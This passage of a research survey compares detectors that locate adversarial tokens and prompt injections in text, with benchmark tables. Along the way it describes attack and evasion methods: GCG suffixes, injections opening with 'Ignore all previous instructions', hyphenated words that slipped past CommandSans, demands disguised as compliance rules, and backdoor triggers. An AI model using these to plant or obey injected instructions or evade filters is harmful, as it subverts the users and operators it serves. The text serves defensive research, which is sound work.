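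*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector called Rennervate on texts in which every injected token is labelled. The dataset contains 100,000 injected texts and 10,000 clean ones. Rennervate uses the victim model's attention weights rather than the words themselves. These weights measure how strongly the victim draws on each input token while it writes the first 32 tokens of its answer. Rennervate therefore needs access to the victim's internals, and it can't judge a text until the victim has begun to answer.

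Zhong and colleagues average the scores of neighbouring tokens and classify a text as injected if more than five tokens in a row are flagged. With this rule, Rennervate classified 97.9% to 99.6% of texts correctly across five victim models, and wrongly flagged 0.5% to 2.4% of clean texts. Without averaging, accuracy on one victim fell by 0.4 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Zhong and colleagues give no precision or recall for individual tokens.

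Accuracy varied more on new datasets, from 80% to 100%. In the worst case, the detector missed 35% of the injected texts. Accuracy was at least 92.5% on two attacks absent from training, both of which search automatically for effective strings, but these were tested on only one victim. Like the training examples, these attacks insert a run of tokens, so the rule about runs still helps.

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) uses a similar rule against strings that attackers append to a request to make a model ignore its safety training. It divides the text into segments of roughly a sentence and trains BERT to classify each one. If BERT flags a single segment between two that it classifies as clean, the system cancels the flag. Such rules remove many false alarms, but they would also discard a correct flag on a single altered word such as "beast". The high accuracy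 of detectors for injected text is therefore a poor guide to how well token classifiers find word substitutions.

In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) make a more informative comparison by varying what the labels mean. They trained one token classifier on labelled prompt injections and another, CommandSans, on 4,000 harmless texts in which GPT-4 had marked every instruction addressed to an AI system. Instructions to people, such as a request in an email to send documents, counted as clean. For a third classifier, CommandSans*, they added 5,431 texts with injections and randomly inserted extra characters and tags during training. Each classifier deletes the tokens it flags. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded against OpenAI models on four benchmarks.

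| Benchmark | No defence | Trained on injections | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 34.7 | 21.9 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| BIPIA | 57.1 | 56.5 | 13.8 | 26.5 |
| InjecAgent | 46.4 | 14.2 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| SEP | 68.3 | 65.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 |

The classifier trained on injections helped most on InjecAgent, where the attacks open with stock phrases such as "Ignore all previous instructions", and made almost no difference on BIPIA, whose attacks avoid such phrases. This suggests that the classifier had learned the typical wording of its training attacks. Adding injections to CommandSans similarly improved results on InjecAgent but worsened them on BIPIA, although the random characters and tags may have contributed.

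On a fifth benchmark, Das and colleagues measured token-level recall, the share of injected tokens that each classifier removed. With GPT-4o as the victim model, recall was 79% for the classifier trained on injections and 95% for CommandSans.

People asked by Das and colleagues to attack CommandSans succeeded by putting hyphens inside the words of an instruction. This character edit caused the classifier to miss commands that the victim model could still follow. CommandSans*, whose training data included random characters, stopped all the attacks of this type that had worked against CommandSans.

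The broader label may also cause more false flags. Das and colleagues compared cleaned texts from SEP with the originals and found that 82% matched exactly after cleaning with CommandSans, compared with 95% for the classifier trained on injections. *PARSE* (2026) suggests, but does not test, that a classifier trained on the broader label might also flag "shall" in legal documents as a command to an AI system.

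## Detectors that need no examples of attacks

A detector trained on labelled attacks can learn features specific to those attacks, as the classifier trained on prompt injections did with stock phrases. A detector can instead learn what ordinary text looks like and flag tokens that depart from it. It may flag a word because the word is rare, because a language model gives it a low probability in its context, or because a model trained to spot substituted words classifies it as one. Each signal helps only if the attacker's edits produce it.

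### Rare words

Word frequency helps detect attacks if they tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes and colleagues checked this by counting how often each word occurred in the victim model's training data. On IMDb, the words that PWWS replaced had an average log frequency of 6.9 and their substitutes 4.4, or roughly 1,000 occurrences compared with 80. On SST-2, the averages were 4.8 and 2.9, but much of that gap came from substitutes that never occurred in the training data. Without those words, the substitutes averaged 4.0.

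The attack's search for damaging words does not cause this gap. When Mozes and colleagues replaced random words in IMDb reviews with random WordNet synonyms, the average fell even further, from 7.6 to 3.4. This is probably because running text consists mostly of common words, while a synonym list includes both rare and common words.

Frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), their word-frequency detector that beat DISP on PWWS texts, replaces rare words with commoner ones and checks whether the victim changes its mind:

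1. It marks every word whose log frequency in the victim's training data is below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word, it collects the synonyms in WordNet and the nearest neighbours in an embedding (six for IMDb, eight for SST-2).
3. It picks the candidate that is most frequent in the training data and swaps it in if it is more frequent than the marked word.
4. It runs the victim on the original text X and the new text X′. If y is the class predicted for X, and f(X)_y is the probability that the victim gives to that class, FGWS flags the text when f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

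In the earlier example, PWWS replaced "smart sweet" with "impertinent odoriferous", and the victim model classified the altered text as negative with 56.3% confidence. After FGWS restored both original words, the model classified the text as positive with 99.9% confidence, so the probability of "negative" fell by about 0.56.

FGWS trains no model, but Mozes and colleagues used attack examples to choose δ. They attacked the validation texts with a simple method that picks the most damaging WordNet synonym, then kept the δ that gave the best detection. They set γ so that FGWS flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. On IMDb, FGWS caught 92% of successful texts from the attack used for tuning and 82% from the genetic attack. It caught a smaller share from PWWS. With false positives limited to 1% or 5% of clean texts, detection rates across the attacks ranged from 34% to 90% on IMDb and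 from 32% to 67% on SST-2.

An attacker could evade FGWS by choosing substitutes as common as the words they replace. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues found that this restriction made the attacks much weaker, because it left fewer substitutes to choose from. They did not publish detection rates for the attacks that still succeeded.

FGWS marks misspellings because they are rare, but it cannot replace them, since a synonym list has no entry for a word like "moviemakng". For this reason, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, left FGWS out of their tests on TextBugger and DeepWordBug.

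### Improbable words

A common word can still be out of place. Surprisal measures this with a language model: the surprisal of a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the token in its context. This signal assumes that the attacker's words are less predictable than those an ordinary writer would choose. Perplexity summarises the surprisal of a whole text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp((s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n),

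where sₜ is the surprisal of token t.

The averaging hides small edits in long texts. If an attacker replaces one token with another that is about 150 times less probable, the surprisal at that position rises by 5. If the other tokens' surprisals stay the same, the perplexity of a 19-token sentence rises by 30%, but that of a 262-token review rises by only 2%.

Attacks that change a larger share of the words are easier to detect. TextFooler changed 22% of the words in the short news items of AG News and 6.1% of those in IMDb reviews. If each change added 5 to a word's surprisal, perplexity would triple for the news items and rise by 36% for the reviews. When Zhu and colleagues used the perplexity given by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to detect TextFooler, the AUC was higher on AG News (88.6%) than on IMDb (75.1%).

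Ordinary texts also differ widely in perplexity because some contain more names, slang and unusual phrasing than others. An attacked review in plain language can therefore score lower than a clean one. On Yelp, a perplexity threshold that flagged 10% of clean reviews caught only 13.9% of those altered by TF-adj (a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on meaning and grammar), compared with the 10% that random flagging would have caught.

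A detector called ONION removes each word in turn and flags those whose removal makes the rest of the text much more probable, as measured by perplexity. Li, Wu and colleagues tested it on backdoor attacks in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023). In these attacks, an attacker adds trigger words to some of the victim's training texts so that the same words later force the model to give a chosen answer. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded almost every time. ONION cut their success rate by 69 percentage points on AG News but by only 0.1 points on IMDb, where removing one word hardly changes the perplexity.

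Later work on prompts uses each token's own surprisal, which avoids averaging across tokens. But GPT-2 computes a token's surprisal only from the words before it, so the score cannot reflect later words that show the token fits badly.

### Words that look like substitutes

Replaced token detection trains a model, the discriminator, directly to find words that another language model, the generator, has substituted. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method to pre-train language models with less compute, not to detect attacks.

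Training begins by masking about 15% of the tokens in an ordinary text. The generator, a small masked language model, gives a probability to every possible token at each masked position. Its loss is

L_G = −Σ log p_G(xᵢ | masked text),

summed over the masked positions, where xᵢ is the original token. The training program then draws a token at random from the generator's probabilities to fill each gap. In "Old-form moviemaking at its best", it might fill a gap at the end with "finest" or "heart".

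The discriminator reads the completed text and estimates, for every position t, the probability Dₜ that the token is the original. Its loss is

L_D = −Σ log Dₜ (over original tokens) − Σ log(1 − Dₜ) (over replaced tokens).

If the generator produces "best" again, the token counts as original. Training minimises L_G + λL_D, averaged over many texts, where λ sets the weight of the discriminator's loss. Clark and colleagues then keep only the discriminator.

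The discriminator uses the same cross-entropy loss as DISP, with 1 − Dₜ as the probability that a token is perturbed. But DISP learns from simulated attacks, while ELECTRA learns from a small language model's guesses, made without any victim model. Using ELECTRA as a detector therefore assumes that an attacker's substitutes fit their context badly in much the same way as those guesses do.

ELECTRA's scores alone produce many false alarms. Li, Wu and colleagues counted the clean texts in which ELECTRA classified at least one token as replaced. The last column below gives an estimate of the error rate per word based on these figures, assuming independent errors and texts of average length.

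| Dataset | Average length in words | Clean texts with a flag | Implied false flags per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19.3 | 23.8% | 1.4% |
| AG News | 38.4 | 42.1% | 1.4% |
| IMDb | 231.1 | 93.0% | 1.1% |
| OLID (tweets) | 23.9 | 74.3% | 5.5% |

The implied rate of false flags per word is similar for news and both kinds of film review, so text length accounts for most of the difference between 24% and 93%. Tweets have about four times as many false flags per word, which Li, Wu and colleagues attribute to the noisy language of Twitter.

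ELECTRA's training may also make it flag tokens too readily. In one experiment by Clark and colleagues, the generator guessed 65% of masked tokens correctly. With 15% of tokens masked, at least about 5% of the tokens the discriminator saw would have been replacements, far more than in clean text.

### How RTD-Guard reaches a verdict

RTD-Guard, the detector by Zhu and colleagues, uses ELECTRA's scores to choose which tokens to test, then decides whether the input is an attack based on how the victim model responds. It uses the published ELECTRA discriminator without further training.

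The discriminator first gives each token a replacement probability, pᵢ = 1 − Dᵢ. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, however high or low these are. It then runs the victim on the original text x and on the masked text xᵐ. If c is the class that the victim predicts for x, the detection score is

S = (f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c)².

RTD-Guard flags the text if S exceeds a threshold. Zhu and colleagues used a validation set to choose the default of 0.09, so the victim's confidence must change by more than 0.3.

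One example used to illustrate RTD-Guard is a news item about an email scam. TextFooler-style substitutions turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter", and the victim model changed its label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and part of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" earlier in the text. The victim model then chose science and technology with 96% confidence. The probability of world news therefore fell by at least 0.50, giving a score of at least 0.25.

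The method relies on predictions being easier to change for attacked texts than for clean ones. Most attacks stop searching once the predicted class flips, so the victim model often has low confidence in the new class. Removing a few of the altered words can then be enough to restore the original prediction. Removing five odd-looking words from a clean text usually leaves the prediction unchanged.

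RTD-Guard queries the victim model twice per text. It needs the model's confidence but no access to its internals, so a service that returns only a label would not be enough. The discriminator must also suit the language of the text.

### Results on four word-substitution attacks

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on AG News, IMDb and Yelp, with a BERT classifier as the target. They used the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, which contains texts altered by TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj. RTD-Guard had the best or equal best AUC, F1 and detection rate at a 10% false-positive rate in 11 of the 12 pairings of dataset and attack. The exception was TF-adj on IMDb, where it caught 96.3% of attacked texts, compared with 98.7% for RDE, the detector Yoo and colleagues proposed.

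RDE flags texts whose representation inside the victim is unlike those of the training texts. WDR deletes each word in turn and trains a classifier on the resulting changes in the victim's confidence. GradMask masks the words that most influence the victim's prediction. The table gives each detector's AUC on AG News, as a percentage, and the time it took to process 2,444 texts.

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj | Seconds |
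|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 88.6 | 86.9 | 66.3 | 65.9 | 123.1 |
| FGWS | 84.2 | 91.0 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 78.3 |
| RDE | 97.1 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 63.9 |
| WDR | 97.2 | 96.9 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 384.1 |
| GradMask | 96.4 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 168.3 |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 35.3 |

Perplexity and FGWS do far worse on BAE than on TextFooler. BAE takes its substitutes from a masked language model, which tends to propose words that are probable in context and often common, so both signals weaken. RTD-Guard's AUC falls by only 0.6 points. ELECTRA's discriminator learned from substitutes of this kind, and BAE's may be easier to detect than those from ELECTRA's generator, because BAE picks the candidate that most harms the victim model's performance even if another fits the context better. This result suggests that BAE is not especially hard for replaced token detection,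 although it seemed like one of the hardest attacks for a token-level detector.

FGWS does not always do worse on attacks that use a masked language model. Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, found that its accuracy on TextFooler and BERT-Attack differed by at most 0.3 percentage points on each of three datasets. The weakness may therefore come from how particular attacks filter their candidates.

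Most of RTD-Guard's running time goes on the victim model, which has to make two passes over the texts and took 8.9 seconds for one. ELECTRA comes in three sizes, with 14 million, 110 million and 335 million parameters, and Zhu and colleagues used the largest in the main test. At a 10% false-positive rate, the three sizes caught 90.9%, 97.1% and 98.1% of BAE texts from AG News. The total running times were 28.8, 33.1 and 35.3 seconds, so the small model saves little time. The largest model was not always the best. On Yelp, for instance, the middle model caught 99.3% of TextFooler attacks and the largest caught 99.1%.

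Like the benchmark, the test includes only successful attacks. Gao, Dou and colleagues also tested FGWS with failed attacks included, and its accuracy on TextFooler texts from IMDb dropped from 74.7% to 62.1%. RTD-Guard would probably miss many failed attacks too, because the victim model already gives the right answer, and that answer is less likely to change when the altered words are removed. Missing these attacks does no immediate harm to the victim's output, but the operator would lose an early warning that someone is probing the model.

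Zhu and colleagues also did not test short texts, leaving out the benchmark's SST-2 dataset, where the median length is 16 words. Masking five tokens in such a sentence would blank out nearly a third of it and could easily change the victim model's confidence even if nobody had altered the text.

### Influential words and ill-fitting words

GradMask also masks suspicious words and tracks the victim model's confidence, but it uses the model's gradients to rank the words. This suits attacked texts because an attacker has usually edited the words with the most influence on the model's output.

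In a clean text, however, the most influential words are those that carry its meaning. A gradient method would probably mask "best" in "Old-form moviemaking at its best", removing the praise that justified the victim's correct answer. Masking more words removes more of this evidence, so the victim's confidence shifts more on clean text. When Zhu and colleagues raised the number of masked words, GradMask's F1 dropped, mainly because it wrongly flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's results stayed stable or improved.

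Masking the words that fit their context least well does less damage because those words are often unimportant to the prediction. According to Zhu and colleagues, the words in clean text that ELECTRA scores as least natural tend to be names, rare terms and connecting words. But a team's name can be enough to identify a news item as sport, and an unusual adjective may be the only word that expresses a reviewer's opinion. RTD-Guard nevertheless did as well on news as on reviews.

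GradMLMD, by Zhang and colleagues, also uses gradients but adds a step to protect clean text. It selects the 30% of words with the largest gradients and masks them one at a time. The masked language model RoBERTa proposes three replacements for each masked word, and the victim model classifies the text with each replacement. The detection score is the number of replacements that change the victim's original prediction, divided by three times the number of words in the text.

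If the word was clean, RoBERTa often restores it or proposes a similar one, so the prediction stays the same, but if an attacker had changed it, RoBERTa's proposals tend to undo the attack. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this refilling step by removing it from GradMLMD and adding it to GradMask. The table gives the F1 for whole texts from AG News, with BERT as the victim model.

| Detector | PWWS | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
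|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradMask | 0.955 | 0.969 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| GradMask with refilling | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| GradMLMD without refilling | 0.905 | 0.950 | 0.905 | 0.889 |
| GradMLMD | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.947 | 0.939 |

Refilling helped both detectors against every attack, but it did not help RTD-Guard. When Zhu and colleagues had ELECTRA's generator fill the masked positions, detection of BAE on AG News fell from 98.1% to 95.2%, and detection of TextFooler stayed at 97.5%. This may be because refilling mainly repairs the damage from masking important clean words, and RTD-Guard masks fewer of them.

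Neither study tested GradMLMD against RTD-Guard. Both included GradMask, but they used different samples and thresholds, so the two detectors' leads over GradMask are only roughly comparable. On TextFooler texts from AG News, GradMLMD's F1 was 1.2 points above GradMask's and RTD-Guard's was 1.8 points above. On IMDb, GradMLMD had the larger lead, at 2.6 points compared with 1.4 for RTD-Guard.

GradMLMD needs the victim model's gradients, and Zhang and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1, which requires labelled examples of attacked texts. It is also much slower than RTD-Guard on long texts. For a 262-word review, GradMLMD selects 79 words and runs the victim model on 237 completed texts, while RTD-Guard queries the model twice.

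### How independent of the attack RTD-Guard is

Zhu and colleagues call RTD-Guard's design attack-agnostic. The discriminator's training used no attack examples, and an operator could set the threshold from clean text alone by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate. But all four attacks in the test substitute words, and TF-adj is a variant of TextFooler. The results show that RTD-Guard can detect substitutes from synonym lists, embeddings and a masked language model, but not whether it can detect other kinds of edit.

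Zhu and colleagues did not test character attacks, arguing that spelling checkers can often filter out typing errors. This is a weak reason, because the spelling corrector in DISP's tests wrongly flagged many clean words. RTD-Guard may well work on misspellings, because a misspelt word breaks into a sequence of subwords that ELECTRA would probably flag. But that one word could use up several of the five masks. GradMLMD's results are somewhat encouraging. It uses a similar cycle of masking and checking, and detected TextBugger and DeepWordBug with an F1 of about 0.94 on AG News, but it used attack examples to set its threshold.

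Zhu and colleagues also did not score how well RTD-Guard locates edits, but they printed three attacked news items with the masked tokens marked. Of the 14 masks shown, 11 fall on altered words and 3 on clean ones. The items contain 16 altered words, and the masks cover at least part of 10. In the item with the most edits, RTD-Guard left six altered words in place, and the victim model still returned to the right answer. Five masks are often enough to defeat an attack even when they miss some of the altered words. TextFooler typically changes about 16 words in a 262-word IMDb review, so five masks would leave at least 11 of them in place.

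An earlier defence, *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021), gives better evidence of localisation, though on an easier task. It used ELECTRA's discriminator to find the trigger words of backdoor attacks, although Zhu and colleagues later described their own work as the first to use replaced token detection against adversarial texts. Li, Mekala and colleagues inserted ordinary words such as "director" at random positions in IMDb reviews, with about 425 reviews for each trigger word. Depending on the word, ELECTRA gave it the highest score of any token in 334 to 395 reviews, or 79% to 93% of that total. The true rates may be slightly lower, because these counts could include reviews that already contained the word.

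A word inserted at random usually breaks the grammar around it, but a chosen synonym doesn't have to. Because ELECTRA's discriminator is public, an attacker could also use it to discard any substitute it scores as suspicious. Zhu and colleagues did not test this attack.

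## Finding adversarial tokens in prompts

Because a general language model writes free text instead of choosing from a few classes, an attacker no longer has to preserve the meaning of an existing text and can add to it instead. Some attacks append a string to a request so that the model answers instead of refusing, while prompt injection adds an instruction to a document. In both cases, the perturbed tokens usually form a span. There is no original wording to restore, so repair means deleting the span.

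Assuming that the perturbed tokens form a single contiguous span makes the search much smaller. There are about a billion ways to label the tokens of a 30-token prompt as clean or perturbed, but only 465 ways to choose a single span. A detector can also add up weak evidence from neighbouring tokens.

### Surprisal with a penalty for switching

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, combine each token's surprisal with the labels of its neighbours. Their detector gives token i the label cᵢ = 0 if it is clean and cᵢ = 1 if it is adversarial, and each label comes with a probability for the token:

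- For a clean token, a language model supplies the probability from the preceding tokens, p₀,ᵢ = p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).
- An adversarial token counts as a random draw from the N tokens in the vocabulary made up of ASCII characters (basic letters, digits and punctuation), so p₁,ᵢ = 1/N.

Choosing the likelier label for each token separately would flag every token with a surprisal above log N, including rare names in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues therefore add a penalty λ for each switch between clean and adversarial, and a cost μ for each adversarial label. In the version that Hu and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2025, the detector chooses the labels that minimise

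−Σ [(1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁,ᵢ] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ.

The term |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| is 1 where two neighbouring labels differ and 0 elsewhere. (The first version of the paper printed the λ term with the opposite sign, which would reward switching, although its algorithm penalises it.)

In the invented example below, λ is 4, μ is 0 and log N is 10. The penalty for labelling a token clean is then its surprisal, and the penalty for labelling it adversarial is always 10. The first token has no context and would look improbable in any text, so Hu and colleagues set its two penalties equal.

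| Token | Surprisal | Cheapest total if clean | Cheapest total if adversarial | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please | set to 10 | 10 | 10 | clean |
| thank | 5 | 15 | 20 | clean |
| Ottoline | 13 | 28 | 29 | clean |
| for | 2 | 30 | 39 | clean |
| lunch | 6 | 36 | 44 | clean |
| ~= | 14 | 50 | 50 | adversarial |
| vex | 15 | 65 | 60 | adversarial |
| of | 8 | 72 | 70 | adversarial |
| Qu | 16 | 88 | 80 | adversarial |

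Each total covers all the tokens up to that row. The adversarial total for "vex" is 60, which is 10 plus the smaller of 50 (staying adversarial after "~=") and 50 + 4 (switching from clean). At the last token, the adversarial total is lower than the clean total, 80 compared with 88, so the detector traces the choices that led to it back to the start. Computation grows linearly with prompt length.

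Without the penalty, the detector would flag "Ottoline" and miss "of". With it, flagging "Ottoline" would reduce that token's loss by 3 but add two switches, which carry a total penalty of 8. Labelling "of" as clean would reduce its loss by 2 and add the same penalty.

The penalty also prevents the method from detecting attacks that change single words. Hu and colleagues used a λ of 20 in their main test. If N is about 50,000, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, the detector flags a lone token in the middle of a prompt only if its surprisal is at least about 50, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10²². A substitution such as "beast" for "best" would never be that improbable.

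### From labels to probabilities

The optimisation version gives one set of labels and no indication of how certain they are. The probabilistic version gives every possible labelling c a probability:

p(c | x) = exp(−cost(c)) / Z,

where cost(c) is the quantity that the first version minimises and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding up the labellings in which a token is adversarial gives that token's probability. A similar step-by-step calculation avoids listing them all.

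In the example, "Ottoline" has a 0.9% probability of being adversarial and "of" has 99.6%. The probability that the prompt contains no adversarial token is about 1 in 8,700, and subtracting this from 1 gives a score for the whole prompt.

Real strings can give far more extreme figures. Hu and colleagues show an attacked request for which the probability that it contains no adversarial token is about 10⁻²⁷. Such figures depend on the assumption that every token is either ordinary text or drawn uniformly at random, so they overstate how certain we should be.

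### How well it locates the string

Hu and colleagues generated 107 adversarial strings with GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that searches for effective sequences of tokens. They combined these with requests in plain language, and used 107 requests without a string as clean examples. The detector needs no training and runs on an ordinary processor, since the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, supplies the probabilities. The first version of the paper gives these scores:

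| Measure | Optimisation | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall and F1 for whole prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Token precision | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Token recall | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Token F1 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Intersection over union | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Intersection over union measures how well the predicted span matches the true one. It is the number of tokens in both spans divided by the number in at least one.

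At these rates, the optimisation version would find about 16 of the 20 tokens in an adversarial string, miss 4 and wrongly flag 9 clean ones. Since it flagged none of the clean requests, the false flags must be in attacked prompts, probably next to the string. Deleting the flagged tokens could therefore remove part of the user's request and leave part of the attack.

The perfect scores for whole prompts come from an easy test, with 107 clean prompts written in plain language. A detector with a 3% false-positive rate would have about a 4% chance of classifying all of them correctly. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity without any attack, so a perplexity filter may raise many false alarms.

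Hu and colleagues also tried larger GPT-2 models and Llama 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Every model classified all the prompts correctly. The first version of the paper reports the same token scores, to four decimal places, for all eight models. This is almost certainly wrong, because GPT-2 and Llama 2 split text into different tokens. In a revised version, Hu and colleagues tuned λ and μ for each model and concluded that larger models locate the strings better. They chose the settings that gave the greatest overlap and describe no separate validation set, so the tuned scores may be too high.

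### Strings that read like ordinary text

GCG strings suit this method because the search that produces them ignores fluency, so they often look random. Other attacks search for strings that are both effective and fluent. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 attacked prompts from five attacks, including GCG and several that favour fluency. They added 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexity of three of the more fluent attacks.

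Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC of 0.46 to 0.51 across six victim models, which is no better than chance. The selection of harmless prompts almost guarantees this, so the result does not show how well perplexity would work on ordinary traffic. The same selection makes the data a good test of whether signals other than perplexity remain.

Their detector, CPD Online, uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token before seeing it:

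H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

CPD Online rescales the entropy at each position t to a value Zₜ, using the typical entropy of the system prompt (the operator's fixed instructions to the model) as a baseline. It then keeps a running total,

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ),

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. One unusual value soon fades from the total, while a long run of slightly raised values accumulates. The penalty in Hu and colleagues' method has a similar effect.

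Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the running total and the signal separately on Llama 2 7B. The table gives the F1 for whole prompts.

| Rule | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value at any one token | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Running total | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Accumulating evidence mattered more than the choice of signal, and surprisal did better than entropy. So even when prompts are matched for perplexity, surprisal helps locate the unusual tokens, information that is hidden by averaging over the whole prompt. Hu and colleagues' detector would probably miss much of this information, because it compares surprisal with that of a random draw, and fluent tokens stay well below that level.

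CPD Online also located the strings fairly well. At the threshold with the best F1, none of its alarms on attacked prompts came before the added string. About 20% of the prompts that triggered an alarm were harmless, compared with 34% to 45% for detectors that averaged surprisal over windows of 1 to 20 tokens. Half the prompts in this test were attacks, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms in normal use.

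CPD Online's advantage over the best window disappeared when Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one attack out while setting the threshold and then tested on that attack. Mean F1 was 0.45 to 0.49 for CPD Online and 0.47 to 0.51 for the best window. Both scores are low partly because each test combined only one attack with the harmless prompts, so attacks made up a smaller share of the prompts.

### What gives away a fluent instruction

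An instruction planted in a document can be written in ordinary English. Suppose it has 20 tokens with an average surprisal of 4, and log N is 10. Under Hu and colleagues' objective, the penalty is 80 for labelling the instruction clean and 200, plus the penalty for switching labels, for labelling it adversarial. A longer instruction with the same average surprisal would widen this gap. If the surrounding document also has that average, no threshold on average surprisal can separate the two.

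A detector of such instructions has to learn the text's purpose. CommandSans, the token classifier by Das and colleagues, looks for instructions addressed to an AI system. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) instead compares each sentence with the user's request, because an injected sentence may fit the surrounding text but conflict with that request. Rennervate, by Zhong and colleagues, uses the victim model's attention, so it can respond to how that model processes a passage even when the wording looks harmless.

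Finding the malicious instruction may not be enough, because an attacker can also plant material for that instruction to use. On questions about code, CommandSans reduced the attack success rate only from 35.5% to 35.0%. Das and colleagues found that it neutralised the malicious instructions but left the accompanying malicious code in place. Rennervate also tends to leave such material behind.

*PromptLocate* (2025) divides the text into segments and finds those that contain injected instructions. It then looks for injected data, which generally follows the instructions and does not fit the rest of the document.

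Some injections may contain no recognisable instruction. In Das and colleagues' test with human attackers, one of 360 submissions got past CommandSans by presenting its demand as a compliance rule. *PARSE* describes attacks written to look like normal professional documents, and notes that nobody appears to have tested token-level instruction detectors on them.

### Training on plain injections

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, trained detectors on nearly 38,000 documents from two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. They left 40% of the documents clean and inserted an instruction at the start, middle or end of each of the others. The training data included only the simplest attack, which adds the instruction and nothing else.

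The tests added four attacks not used in training: telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, using special characters to suggest a break in the text, faking a completed answer, and combining such methods. The injected instructions were for phishing, advertising and propaganda. The trained detectors performed satisfactorily, whereas general language models and existing open-source detectors struggled. But every unseen attack contained a plain instruction like those in training, so the test attacks differed fairly little from the training data.

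Chen and colleagues also compared two ways of removing the injected instruction. One classifies each sentence and drops those flagged as injected. The other trains a model to write out the injected instruction, then deletes the longest passage shared by the model's output and the document. The sentence method worked better overall, but the extraction method did better on instructions at the end of a document, where attacks were most effective. *PromptLocate* points out that dropping whole sentences is limited because an attacker can put an instruction inside a legitimate sentence.

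### The cost on harmless text

Chen and colleagues' detectors rarely flagged clean documents from the dataset used in training, but they did flag some from the other dataset. These false alarms were less common with stronger models and more fluent documents.

Rennervate's false-positive rate can vary so much between victim models that a low rate with one is little evidence of a low rate with another. Zhong and colleagues tested Rennervate on harmless texts from five unfamiliar combinations of tasks, including grammar correction and sentiment analysis. With Llama 2 as the victim, it wrongly flagged 8% to 12.5% of them, compared with 0.5% on the original test set. The highest rate for any combination was 2.7% with ChatGLM and 21.5% with Falcon.

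CommandSans deletes flagged tokens instead of blocking the whole document, so a false flag does less harm. Das and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for AI agents that use tools such as email and online banking. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. CommandSans* was also trained on injections, and the last column shows results for an input-level detector that stops the agent when it finds an injection.

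| Victim model | No defence | CommandSans | CommandSans* | Blocking detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 68.0 | 74.2 | 9.3 |

The blocking detector makes the agent almost useless. The effect of CommandSans is harder to judge, because GPT-4o completed five more tasks with it and Gemini completed eleven fewer. There is no obvious reason why deleting text from harmless documents would help an agent, so these differences are probably partly due to chance, although the deletions could also have caused some of Gemini's drop.

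Das and colleagues also compared the flagged tokens with those GPT-4 had labelled as instructions in the documents and tool outputs that agents received. The first row below comes from AgentDojo and the second from the test with human attackers. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Source of text | Trained on injections | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 78%, 55% | 95%, 75% | 96%, 91% |
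| Human attackers | 79%, 64% | 98%, 41% | 97%, 67% |

CommandSans rarely flagged tokens that GPT-4 had left unmarked, but it missed many that GPT-4 had marked. Its recall was lowest on the human attackers' emails, where the classifier trained on injections found more of the marked tokens. This comparison puts CommandSans at a disadvantage, because the participants could see which parts of their emails it removed and had revised them to get past it. Even so, only 2.8% of the attacks succeeded with CommandSans in place, compared with 34.4% without a defence, so removing part of an instruction is evidently often enough to stop it.

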